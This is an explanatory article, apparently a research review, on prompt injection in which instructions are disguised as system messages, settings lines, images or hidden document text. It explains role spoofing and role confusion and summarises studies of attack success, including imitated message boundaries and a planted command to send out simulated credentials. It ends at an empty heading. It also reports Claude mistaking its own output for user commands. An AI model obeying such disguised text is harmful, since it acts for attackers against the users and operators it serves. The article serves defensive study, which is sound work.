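# Instructions Disguised as System Configuration, Screenshots or Document Structure: How They Mislead Language Models and How Defences Respond

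## What does it mean to disguise an instruction as something else?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If the attack succeeds, the model follows text from a less trusted source as if it came from a more trusted one. The problem has grown because companies now connect these models to mailboxes, web browsers and file storage, where strangers write much of what the model reads. Some attackers write a plain order and hope the model follows it. Others make the order look like a system message or a settings file, or put it in a screenshot or in a part of a document that readers don't see.

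In a harmless example, a small company uses an assistant to summarise incoming invoices. An employee uploads a supplier's PDF and asks how much the company owes and by when. Between the last item and the total, the invoice has an extra line formatted like an application setting, with a short label and a value. The line sets summaries to appear in capital letters, though nobody at the company chose that. If the summary comes back in capitals, the model has treated text from the supplier's invoice as a setting of the application.

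### How the invoice reaches the model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next one. Anything meant to shape the answer has to be in that sequence, so the application collects text from several places. The developer has written a system prompt, which contains the assistant's standing instructions, and the employee has typed a request. The PDF first goes through text extraction, which turns it into plain text and often loses the columns, fonts and positions that show a human reader what each line is for.

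The application then has to join these pieces, and many developers do this with a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps that the software fills at run time. According to *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), a study of one such template language, the boundary between instruction and data in the finished prompt is marked only by text, and the model has to infer which parts carry authority.

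Chat models label each message with a role, which shows who it comes from, and a chat template, a fixed format, turns the labelled messages into one sequence. The format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models has five roles, listed here in order of priority when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. (The developer role there holds what most people call the system prompt, while the system role holds details such as the current date.) A tool message contains whatever a program returned to the model, for instance the text of the invoice if the assistant opened the file itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the user label is meant to mark text that comes from outside and needs a response, while the model should use text with the tool label to inform its answer but never treat it as a command.

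Special tokens are reserved markers that show where a message begins, where its header gives way to its content, and where it ends. Only the software around the model can insert them. Suppose the supplier typed a copy of such a marker into the invoice. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software would break the copy into several ordinary tokens, so the token sequence would still differ from that of a genuine marker. In principle, this makes it possible to tell who sent any passage, because its role is the one named straight after the latest genuine marker.

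In practice, role labels are less decisive, because special tokens separate messages but not the text within a message. If the application pastes the invoice into the same message as the employee's request, both carry the user label, and only the developer's own punctuation separates them. The label is also just more input to the model. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that nothing inside the model enforces a line between data and instructions, and that the model only predicts the next token. Training teaches a model to give weight to the labels, but the model can still attribute a passage to the wrong role, an error researchers call role confusion.

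### How the attack got its name

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence into French, obeyed an order inside the sentence instead. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), drawing a parallel with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written site joins the fragment to its own command and runs both. Developers building on GPT-3 were joining their instructions to users' text in much the same way.

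Databases can prevent injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Willison hoped for a language model with two such inputs. One OpenAI model of the time accepted an instruction and an input as separate fields, but text in the input field could still override the instruction. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that the approach was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the architecture language models then used.

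The same post contains an early example of an instruction disguised by its format. As a workaround, Goodside had suggested putting the untrusted sentence in quotation marks inside a fixed layout, with one line for the English and one for the French. Brian Mastenbrook got past it with a text that copied the layout. It contained what looked like a finished translation, followed by a new instruction that seemed to be outside the quotation.

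In these first examples the attacker typed directly into the prompt. In February 2023 Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead plant text on a web page and steer a model that read the page for someone else. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems. The planted instructions worked even when a person viewing the page could not see them, and the team also constructed an example with the instruction in an image. They noted that some systems at the time did not apply their input filters to retrieved material.

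Shortly afterwards OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to developers. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* described a format named ChatML, in which input took the form of messages with metadata, though the software still rendered it as tokens. In a note on ChatML, which survives in a copy posted by edwardzjl (2023), OpenAI hoped that marking the source of each piece of text would help to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections. OpenAI also warned that a developer who wrote the whole conversation as one raw string would let users type the markers themselves. The format meant to identify the source of text therefore also gave attackers specific markers to imitate.

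Hand-typed punctuation around untrusted text is even weaker, because an attacker can type the same punctuation. In May 2023, a course with OpenAI's logo on its slides presented such delimiters as a way to avoid prompt injection, and Willison called that part of the course "very misleading".

### Direct and indirect injection

By March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had included the distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. NIST (2025) defines a direct prompt injection as one in which the main user of a system supplies instructions that the application appends to more trusted ones, such as the developer's. In an indirect injection, a third party alters a resource that the model later takes in, and the user is often the person harmed. NIST attributes the weakness to the model receiving data and instructions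 through the same channel.

A more formal version comes from Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey that merges twenty public collections of attacks. They write the model's input as

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the pieces of data: retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs. The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as material. An injection puts the attacker's text into u (direct) or into d (indirect), built so that the model treats it as an instruction of high authority.

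The invoice line is indirect because the supplier wrote it, and the employee may never have noticed it. It arguably stays indirect when the application pastes the invoice into the employee's message, because Damianakis and Psounis, summarising several vendors' documents, place uploaded files and text quoted inside a user message in the same tier as web pages, which have no authority. A special token cannot distinguish the invoice from the employee's own words, since the whole message has one label.

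If the employee had typed the same preference into the chat box, it would have been an ordinary request, and the assistant should have complied. The line is an attack because it overrides the wishes of the people entitled to give the instructions, not because of its wording. This also separates prompt injection from a jailbreak, which targets the model's safety training to obtain content the model would otherwise refuse. The line is a prompt injection even though no safety training forbids capital letters.

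### Three disguises

Format confusion occurs when a model mistakes untrusted content for an authoritative part of its input because of the content's form. Damianakis and Psounis call the technique that exploits this structural spoofing, and they distinguish it from other attacks by keeping the attacker's request the same and looking at what else changes. A bare command to write in capitals relies on the model's readiness to follow instructions. Adding a sentence in which the writer claims to be the finance director makes it social engineering. Formatting the command as a settings notice is structural spoofing, because the layout implies where the command came from without the text claiming it.

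Structural spoofing appears in 35% of the 4,663 attack templates that the survey took from benchmarks. The share was 76% in a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people revised their attacks against a defended email assistant. The second figure shows how often attackers tried the technique against a defence, but it is little evidence of what worked, since only about 2% of distinct submissions across that contest and one other achieved their goal. Only eight of the 29 earlier classifications that the survey compares have a category for structural spoofing, and those from NIST and OWASP, a software security organisation, do not.

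Putting an instruction in an image disguises it even if the words don't imitate anything. If the supplier sends a photograph of the invoice, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can read the instruction from the picture, but the file contains no text for a filter to examine.

Instructions can also be hidden in a document's structure. A PDF or web page can contain invisible text, which text extraction may pass on to the model. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the application. The disguise deceives the recruiter, who sees an ordinary CV.

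Damianakis and Psounis classify images and hidden text as delivery, meaning how an instruction reaches the model, and separate this from how the attacker built the instruction. The distinction is useful because an attacker can combine disguises. The settings notice could be placed in a photograph or a hidden part of the PDF and keep its layout.

| Where the line sits | What the employee sees | What a text filter receives | What the model receives |
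|---|---|---|---|
| In the visible text, laid out as a setting | An odd line | The line | The line |
| In a photograph of the invoice | An odd line | Nothing, unless software first transcribes the image | A picture in which it can read the line |
| In a hidden part of the file | Nothing | The line, if extraction keeps it | The line, if extraction keeps it |

### Where the checks sit

An input check is any filter, classifier or rule that examines content before the model acts on it. A developer can apply one to the uploaded invoice file, the extracted text, or the assembled prompt. *AgentWatcher* (2026) uses a second language model to check the untrusted text, but not the user's question, for signs of injection, including attempts to override the developer's instructions, requests that go beyond the task, and text that poses as a system-level message. Other checks change the text instead of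 judging it. NIST mentions paraphrasing the input or splitting it into different tokens, and notes that this can be expensive or make the model perform worse.

A check can pass the invoice and the model can still go wrong, because the two do not always examine the same thing, most clearly in the case of the photograph. Even when both process identical text, the check may miss instructions that the model understands. Detectors often handle only plain English, as Damianakis and Psounis point out, while the model also understands translated, encoded and reworded instructions. Lists of forbidden phrases have a similar weakness, and David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. The line about capital letters need not contain a suspicious phrase at all.

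The filter and the model also process the line in different contexts. A filter that checks only that line finds a label and a value, the same format invoices use for payment terms and tax numbers. The model processes the line after the developer's real instructions, in the same sequence, and may mistake it for another one. A monitor that is itself a language model can use more of this context, but NIST cautions that such monitors are vulnerable to attack and may fail in the same cases as the model they protect.

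Making the check stricter has a drawback, and *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) offers a way to measure it. One of its test documents is an invoice in four versions. The first is clean, the second contains a malicious request in plain text, the third puts a malicious request inside formatting typical of an attack, and the fourth keeps that formatting but contains nothing malicious. Comparing them shows whether a detector responds to the request or merely to its formatting. Formatting is a poor guide on real invoices, because honest lines are often laid out like settings. A check based on the request instead has to work out that a preference about capital letters is unremarkable from the employee but out of place from the supplier.

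## Why does text that looks like a system message gain authority?

Special tokens let a model reliably work out who sent any passage by reading the role named after the latest genuine marker. Edelman and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can apply this rule with only two layers, and commercial models have dozens. Yet by planting text in tool messages, the same team got every model they tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, to treat an attacker's words as the user's.

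In an attack called role spoofing, the attacker imitates a more trusted role. If the attack works, the model attributes the attacker's text to that role, an error called role confusion. Training a model to respect an instruction hierarchy gives little protection, because the attack relies on the hierarchy. A model that reliably ranks the user above a web page will still follow instructions from the page if it attributes them to the user.

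Text that looks like a system message probably gains authority because ordinary conversations never require a model to learn a reliable rule for identifying who sent a message. In a normal chat log, users write short requests and tools return tables or code, so a model could usually tell them apart without markers. Text that looks like a marker is also nearly always a real one. Several rules therefore give the right answer on almost all the training data, and training does not favour the one that still works when somebody writes text to break the others. Edelman and colleagues sort the unreliable cues into two groups. Content cues are the meaning and style of a passage. Structure cues are the tokens around it that appear to show where a message starts and ends and who sent it. The reliable rule also uses structure, but counts only genuine special tokens.

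In the supplier's invoice, the line about capital letters has a weak content cue, because a developer could plausibly have written it, and a weak structure cue, because it is laid out like a setting.

### Measuring the role a model assigns

When a model obeys an instruction in a tool message, it may have attributed the instruction to the user, or it may have attributed it correctly and obeyed anyway. The model's answers do not show which role it assigned, so Ye and colleagues built role probes to distinguish the two cases.

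As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to predict a property of the text from those numbers. Ordinary conversations would make poor training material for a role probe, since text with the user label also tends to sound like a user, and the probe could learn the sound instead of the label. So the team took 250 passages of web text for each model, none of them conversational, and placed every passage under each role label in turn. The words were the same each time, which left the probe nothing to learn from except the effect of the label. For a token *t* with hidden state *h*, the probe gives a probability for each role, and the probability for the user role is what they call Userness:

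Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*)

Ye and colleagues first tested the probes on a short conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels in place, the user's words averaged 74% Userness (the probe's score for the user role), and the assistant's words averaged 96% on the equivalent score for the assistant role. The scores stayed high, at 75% and 92%, after they deleted all the labels, even though the probes had learned only how labels affect a hidden state. When they labelled the whole conversation as user text, the assistant's words still scored 92% for assistant and 1% for user. They conclude that the model has no separate representations for "labelled as the assistant" and "sounds like the assistant".

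The test closest to a real attack ran four models on 200 conversations from two public collections. It placed user-written text under the tool label, where a request that an attacker hid in a web page would also appear.

| Model | Userness under the user label | Userness under the tool label | Probability of the tool role under the tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
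| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the label lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, a small effect compared with that of the writing. If the label alone determined Userness, the middle column would be near zero.

These are four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of closed models such as GPT-5.4. Much of the detailed work uses gpt-oss-20b, and Ye and colleagues mention in a later write-up that its roles are unusually easy to separate with this kind of probe. Edelman and colleagues retrained role probes on whole conversations to detect attacks, and they considered the original version an inconsistent measuring tool. The exact percentages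 may therefore depend on the probe. The direction of the result is better supported, because it is the same in all four models and from early layers to late ones.

### From misattribution to obedience

A wrong attribution matters only if it changes what the model does. To test whether it does, Ye and colleagues set up gpt-oss-20b as an agent with tools and asked it to summarise a web page containing a command to send a file of simulated credentials to an outside server. They kept the command the same and wrote 212 framings to place around it. Some framings stated outright who was speaking, while others copied the message formats of other models or gave no hint of a role. The team then measured the Userness of the command text alone.

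Over 1,000 trials, the attack success rate rose almost steadily from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Framings that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. A statement that the user is speaking, which anyone can type, thus moved the command towards the internal state that a genuine user label produces.

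Userness still predicted success when Ye and colleagues compared framings that declared the same role. By their regression, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 1.8. The declared role is therefore unlikely to explain the whole relationship, though a framing could still raise Userness and make the command more persuasive in some other way. The 1,000 trials were also limited to one model, one command and ten Wikipedia articles.

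An outside test on newer models supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) ran 2,000 attacks each on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and used an adapted probe to measure how strongly the planted text registered as system text. They report AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. It was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for successful attacks, and 0.63 and 0.76 for failed ones, so the models were more likely to have obeyed text that registered more strongly as system text.

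The researchers replaced some failed attacks with successful variants that had an extra sentence presenting the instruction as authoritative, and that sentence could raise the system score by itself. If this explained the gap in scores between successful and failed attacks, the gap should be larger on Gemma, which had 234 replacements, than on Qwen, which had only 53, but it was smaller. Measuring how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's request worked better on both models, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.89 for successful attacks. Role confusion is therefore one sign that an attack is working, but probably not the best one.

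Correlations like these don't show whether changing the internal state would change the action. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Readable Before Actionable* by editing hidden states. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same command either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. A probe distinguished the request from the note with an AUROC of 0.92 on both models, even after the team reversed the link between quotation marks and role in the probe's training data. A classifier given only surface features such as length and punctuation did no better than chance.

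The team then changed only the part of Qwen's hidden state along the direction separating instructions from data, and recorded which of two tools the model chose. Edits at layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice, although the distinction was already readable there. Edits at layers 18 to 22 changed it in 82% to 98% of cases. In a separate test, an edit along the same direction at layer 24 cut the success rate of attacks from 46% to 26% without making the model worse at its ordinary task.

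This supports a causal role for the distinction, but it also shows that a probe can find information in a layer where changing that information doesn't affect the model's next action. The result is consistent with the finding that labels are weak, because the command in these prompts was always inside a user message, and only the wording of the request made it data. A model might reliably identify what the user wants done with a passage but not which message the passage came from.

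Ye and colleagues also found that text imitating a model's own reasoning gains trust in the same way, although by June 2026 the leading closed models mostly resisted it.

Role confusion can happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues point to several reports of Claude writing text that reads like a user's command and then, in later turns, treating it as a real one. This could be serious for an agent that needs a person's permission to delete files or move money, because it could mistake its own words for that permission.

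### Imitated structure

Most of the evidence so far concerns how text sounds. Edelman and colleagues studied attacks that also imitate message boundaries, so that part of a tool result both looks and reads like a new message from the user.

They measured these attacks in AgentDojo, a public test environment in which agents do everyday tasks while tool results contain planted instructions. A raw success rate would be misleading because a model would refuse some of the attacker's tasks no matter who asked. A model that refuses a suspicious transfer may have recognised the disguise, or it may have believed the request was genuine and still thought it a bad idea. To separate the two, the team ran each task twice. In the control, the real user asked for it after the agent finished its first task. In the injection, the request arrived inside a tool result. The injection-to-control ratio is the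 success rate in the injection divided by the success rate in the control. At 100%, the model follows the disguised request as often as the user's own, and at 0% it never follows it.

| Model | Followed when the user asked | Followed when planted in a tool result | Injection-to-control ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
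| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 shows why the ratio is useful. It carried out fewer than a third of the planted tasks, which looks like fair resistance until one sees that it did about the same for the user. Its caution was about the tasks, and the disguise cost the attacker nothing measurable. (The ratio above 100% is within the margin of error, and Edelman and colleagues doubt that the model really prefers injections.)

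The team also built a second test environment, which drew the user's task and the attacker's from the same pool so that neither was more suspicious than the other. Attack success was above 95% on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it was 72.5%. That model had one of the highest ratios in AgentDojo, so whatever protected it in the second environment did not protect it there.

Edelman and colleagues produced the main AgentDojo figures with escaping switched off, which favours the attacker. Escaping rewrites characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that they no longer work as formatting, and software that returns tool results often does this. The team switched it off to test the models and not the tools around them. With AgentDojo's default escaping, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, at a ratio of 86.6%, but not on Claude Opus 5. In a second output format, also with escaping,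 it worked on both, at 82.6% and 83.6%. How much escaping helped therefore depended on the format and the model. The team did not report escaped results for the other four models.

In all of these tests, the software split any typed copy of a special token into ordinary tokens, but not every deployment does this. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, point out that the result depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and that at least one common setup for running open models turns a typed copy inside a tool result into the real marker. The usual remedy is an option that encodes special tokens as ordinary text. It covers only the markers that a model's configuration declares special, and in 33 of the 67 configurations they examined, it missed markers used around tool output. Under those conditions, even the perfect rule at the start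 of this section would give the wrong answer.

Because the operator controls the tokenizer, Zhan and colleagues could also measure how much authority the genuine token carries. They ran the same planted text through open models twice, once with real special tokens at the imitated boundaries and once with the same characters encoded as ordinary tokens. Splitting a marker into ordinary tokens lengthens the input, so they split ordinary words in the first version to match the length. On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, replacing the real tokens with ordinary ones lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points. On Qwen3-8B the drop was only 8 points, because the model could still recognise the imitated turn from its text while reasoning. When the team suppressed the reasoning, the drop grew to 50 points.

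Models do learn to prefer genuine markers, but they still give imitations some weight. Instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, strengthened the preference in every pair of models the team compared. Edelman and colleagues note that their attacks succeeded on the newest closed models without any real special tokens, whereas Zhan and colleagues had found imitations much weaker. The two studies used different models and different attacks, and neither separates the effects of these differences.

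### Is it style or structure?

Ye and colleagues argue that models identify roles mainly by style. Edelman and colleagues find that models use a mix of content and structure that varies from model to model.

Edelman and colleagues' evidence comes from a test called "Who Said What". They gave the model a conversation, picked a few words that occurred only once in it, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". In one version, they merged several consecutive messages from a real agent conversation into one, so that part of a tool message might read like a user's request with nothing imitating a boundary. In the other, they filled every message with random web text, so that the writing gave no clue to the sender, and put imitated markers around a passage.

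Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong when only the content was misleading, but it failed when the structure was fake. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on misleading content than on fake structure. Qwen3.5-27B was wrong every time in both cases. Gemini's result is evidence that style does not always dominate.

One weakness of the test is that its scores changed with the exact wording of the question. The team also cautions that a model may use different cues in different contexts. They tried several kinds of imitated marker on each model and kept the most effective, so the structure scores are each model's worst results. Finally, a model's answer about who sent a message may not match how it treats that message when acting. A separate check on two open models eases this last concern somewhat, because the models misattributed part of a tool message when, and only when, that part came from an injection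 that had worked on them.

The teams disagree partly because they set out to compare different things. Ye and colleagues found that style outweighed the label in text with no imitated markers, so that experiment could not have shown how strong such markers are. Their agent trials did include copied message headers and bare statements of who was speaking, and these raised Userness considerably. They call style the dominant signal but not the only one, and extend their claim to any cue an attacker can control, so Edelman and colleagues are a little unfair to describe it as a claim about style alone.

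The broader version of the claim fits both sets of results. In the four models Ye and colleagues probed, a passage's style outweighs its genuine label. Across models more generally, the mix of style and structure that gives text authority seems to vary, since at least one widely used model resists misleading style but not fake structure. Nobody has run both methods on the same models. For a developer, success against one kind of disguise is therefore weak evidence of success against the other.

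### Why training fixes one cue at a time

Edelman and colleagues studied how a model comes to rely on role markers or on word choice by training very small, two-layer transformers on artificial conversations. Each role drew its words from a different distribution, and the model had to respond differently depending on which role had produced the last message. Training imitated the stages that real models go through. In the first stage, 90% of the conversations had no markers and 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens, roughly like transcripts on the web. The second stage introduced special tokens as markers. The third added attacks in which a tool message used the user's words, or a user message used the tool's, and trained the model to respond according to the true role.

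The results are easier to follow with the three rules a model might learn set side by side.

| Rule for finding the sender | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Imitated boundary | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the words | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Trust any marker, real or imitated | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Trust only genuine special tokens | Right | Right | Right | Right |

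After the second stage, the small models behaved like the first row. They were nearly perfect on ordinary conversations and imitated boundaries, but failed when a tool message used the user's vocabulary. After the third stage, they behaved like the second row. Misleading content no longer worked, but imitated boundaries now did, and an attack using both kept most of its success. The team also looked at which earlier tokens the models drew on when responding. Before the third stage, these were mostly nearby content words. Afterwards, they were role words at the start of what looked like a message, whether or not the marker before it was real.

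A short calculation shows why the models stopped at the second row. In the two-layer construction that Edelman and colleagues analyse, the model scores every earlier position *j* and takes the sender's role from the one with the highest score. For the two rules that use markers, the score is essentially

score(*j*) = κ*j* + β(*n* + *g* + η*f*)

Here *n* is 1 if the token at that position names the user or tool role, *g* is 1 if a genuine start marker comes just before it, and *f* is 1 if an imitated one does. The large weight β ranks a role word after a marker above everything else, and the smaller term κ*j* selects the most recent one. η sets how much imitations count. At 0 the model ignores them, and at 1 it treats them as genuine.

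In a conversation with no imitated markers, *f* is zero everywhere, so the value of η doesn't affect the result. The last two training stages contained no imitated markers, so their data could not push η towards zero, however long the training went on. The proof shows that the good rule and the bad one give the same results on such data, but not that training will always end up with the bad one.

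Edelman and colleagues then checked whether a full-sized model behaves the same way. Before training, Qwen3.5-27B scored perfectly on ordinary "Who Said What" questions and zero on both kinds of attack. They trained one copy on examples of misleading content and another on imitated markers, then tested both on attacks that neither had seen.

The copy trained on misleading content answered every question about such content correctly. It scored 36.2% on imitated markers and stayed at zero on imitations of Qwen's own message format. The copy trained on markers was right about every imitated marker, including Qwen's own format, but wrong about every case of misleading content. Each copy learned to handle new examples of the attack it was trained on, with little or no benefit against the other attack.

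The test covered only one model and asked it who sent a message, not whether it would act on an instruction. Still, the result may explain why a recent model can resist familiar injections but follow a disguised one. If developers have mostly trained models against suspicious wording, they may have made them depend more on structure without teaching them which structure to trust. Training on both kinds of attack might close this gap, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may close it. But they doubt that adding known cases one by one will produce a reliable rule, since a new kind of imitation could exploit a cue that the training didn't cover.

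### How much authority a system message has

Most of these experiments use text that imitates a user message. Text that imitates a system message should have more influence because the system role ranks higher, but the advantage depends on what the model has learned about system messages.

gpt-oss-20b seems to have learned mainly that system messages come first. Ye and colleagues shuffled the turns of 200 conversations, removed the labels, and inserted the model's usual system prompt, correctly labelled, 100 tokens in. The genuine system prompt scored about 5% for the system role, while unlabelled text at the very beginning scored close to 100%. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, that models fine-tuned to separate system text from user text often used task type and closeness to the start as proxies for the role. Ye and colleagues also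 tested 160 prompts in which the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions. The balance between the system and user scores predicted which instruction the model followed with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length.

This makes it doubtful that such a model treats a fake settings notice halfway down a long invoice as system text. If the model obeys, it may be treating the notice as a request from the user. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 seem to differ, since successful attacks on those models did score higher for the system role in Gupta and Tembey's probe results.

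Models also differ in how much weight they give a real system message. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in a data format and answering in plain prose. They put one requirement in the system message and the other in the user's message, then compared the results with those when both were in the user's message. Moving a requirement into the system message made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often. It made almost no difference in two models, including Gemma-3-27B, whose chat template has no separate system role and adds the system text to the user's message. Three models followed the requirement less often when it was in the system message. The most extreme was Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts.

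Llama may have recognised the system message and followed the user anyway, or it may have misattributed the system message. A probe of its hidden states just before it answered could predict which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction from the prompt's features alone. But the probe doesn't predict which sender the model attributed each instruction to, so its accuracy can't distinguish between the two explanations.

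Attackers who pass text off as a system message should gain the most from a model like Gemma-4-31B, which gives genuine system messages the most weight. Llama-3.1-8B mostly overrules system messages, so an attacker targeting it would probably do better to imitate the user.

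## How do models treat instructions in configuration files?

The line on the supplier's invoice only looks like a setting, but coding agents also work with real configuration. These agents are models that edit and run software inside a project's folder. Developers leave a file of instructions, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the repository (the shared folder that holds a project's code), and the agent's software loads it when a session starts. The agent's makers intend it to follow this file. If an outsider has edited the file, a model can correctly identify the source of every instruction and still do what the attacker wants.

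Fixing role confusion would therefore help with the invoice but not the edited file. In both cases, though, the outcome depends partly on how much weight a model gives an instruction's position, role and label.

### Separating position, role and label

A system prompt comes first in the input, carries the system role and usually reads like a policy. If a model follows a later message instead, it is hard to tell which of these features had no effect. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied them separately in a benchmark called WhoWins. Each of its 1,080 scenarios has a task and up to five instructions that cannot all be followed in one reply. Most concern everyday choices, such as which tool to call first, where to save a file or how to format the output. The instructions come from five sources: the operator who runs the agent, the repository's configuration,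 the user, a tool result, and a note saved from an earlier session. The operator's and repository's instructions both appear in the system message (on gpt-oss, the developer message), each under a line that names its source.

The team kept the wording of each instruction the same and varied how it was delivered. To isolate the effect of role, they sent the operator's policy once as a real system message and once as a user message with the same label line on top. To isolate the effect of position, they swapped the order of competing instructions. They also compared putting two instructions in one message with putting the same two in separate messages.

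WhoWins tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. Twelve of them ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 26 set-ups, and programs scored all 1,887,356 replies. Unless stated otherwise, the WhoWins percentages below are shares of "decided" replies, those that followed one of the competing instructions.

In one scenario, the model has to write the account data that a program returns, and each source specifies a different style for the field names. The table lists the messages in the order the model received them and gives the name of the account owner field in each style.

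| Source | Message | Style requested | Resulting field name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's policy | System | camelCase | accountOwner |
| Repository configuration | The same system message | PascalCase | AccountOwner |
| User | User | kebab-case | account-owner |
| Tool result | Tool | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | ACCOUNT_OWNER |
| The task itself | User | None | |
| Saved note | User | snake_case | account_owner |

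Under the intended ranking of roles, Qwen3-8B should have used one of the first two styles. Running without reasoning, it called the tool again and used the style from the tool result, the lowest-ranked source. The tool's name suggested that it read configuration, which may have made the model more likely to follow the result. Another attempt could easily have ended differently. Even when the researchers predicted the winner of three- and five-way conflicts from the usual outcome for the same arrangement of sources, they were right for only 44% to 70% of replies.

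### What decided the conflicts

When two instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of decided replies. Putting them in separate messages lowered that share by 20 to 61 percentage points, and the later message won in 16 of the 26 set-ups. The operator's policy and the repository's configuration were always in the same message, and models followed whichever came second only 11% to 36% of the time. Which of them a model obeys can therefore depend on the order in which a programmer joined them.

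If the same pattern holds for the invoice, an application that pastes it into the same message as the employee's request would give the advantage to the employee when the request comes first and to the supplier when the invoice does. If the assistant opens the file with a tool instead, the invoice arrives in a later message, and on many of these models the employee would gain little or nothing from having written first. When only the user and a tool result disagreed, gpt-oss-120b followed the user in 69% of decided replies, but Qwen3-14B without reasoning did so in only 53%.

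The system role gave instructions less protection than its rank suggests. When later instructions conflicted with an operator's policy at the start of the conversation, Qwen 3 followed the policy only 6% to 17% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 followed it 12% to 42% of the time. The two gpt-oss models followed it 63% and 76% of the time, which is consistent with OpenAI training them to rank developer messages above user messages.

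In tasks that required the model to call a tool or save a file, a policy surprisingly prevailed less often when it came first in a real system message than when the same labelled text was in a user message. The gap was 6 to 49 points and appeared in all 26 set-ups. These models' chat templates put tool descriptions in the system or developer part of the input, so moving the policy to a user message also moved it after those descriptions. Laddha and colleagues could not separate the two changes, so the result does not establish that a typed label has more authority than the genuine role. Each source also had only one label wording, so the comparison doesn't show how much the label itself contributed.

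The disadvantage did not appear in any set-up for formatting tasks, which gave the model no tools for the task, and on gpt-oss the real role helped by 11 to 14 points. The line about capital letters is a formatting instruction, so the result for tools and files is a poor guide to how a model would treat that line.

The models almost never mentioned that their instructions conflicted. In two-way conflicts, at most 2.92% of decided replies flagged the problem or hedged, though the keyword patterns used to detect this may miss some phrasings. A user whose instruction was not followed would usually have to notice that from the output.

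WhoWins used harmless, undisguised instructions, most of them a single line, so it does not measure attacks. Models might follow a malicious command less often because it looks suspicious, or more often because an attacker has refined the disguise. Results also changed in 50 scenarios that placed longer, realistic text around the instructions, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words. There, gpt-oss followed an operator's opening policy 15 to 30 points less often, while the Qwen models' results shifted in both directions. All 14 models were open-weight, whereas hosted products add system prompts and input handling that outsiders cannot see.

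### Claims of authority

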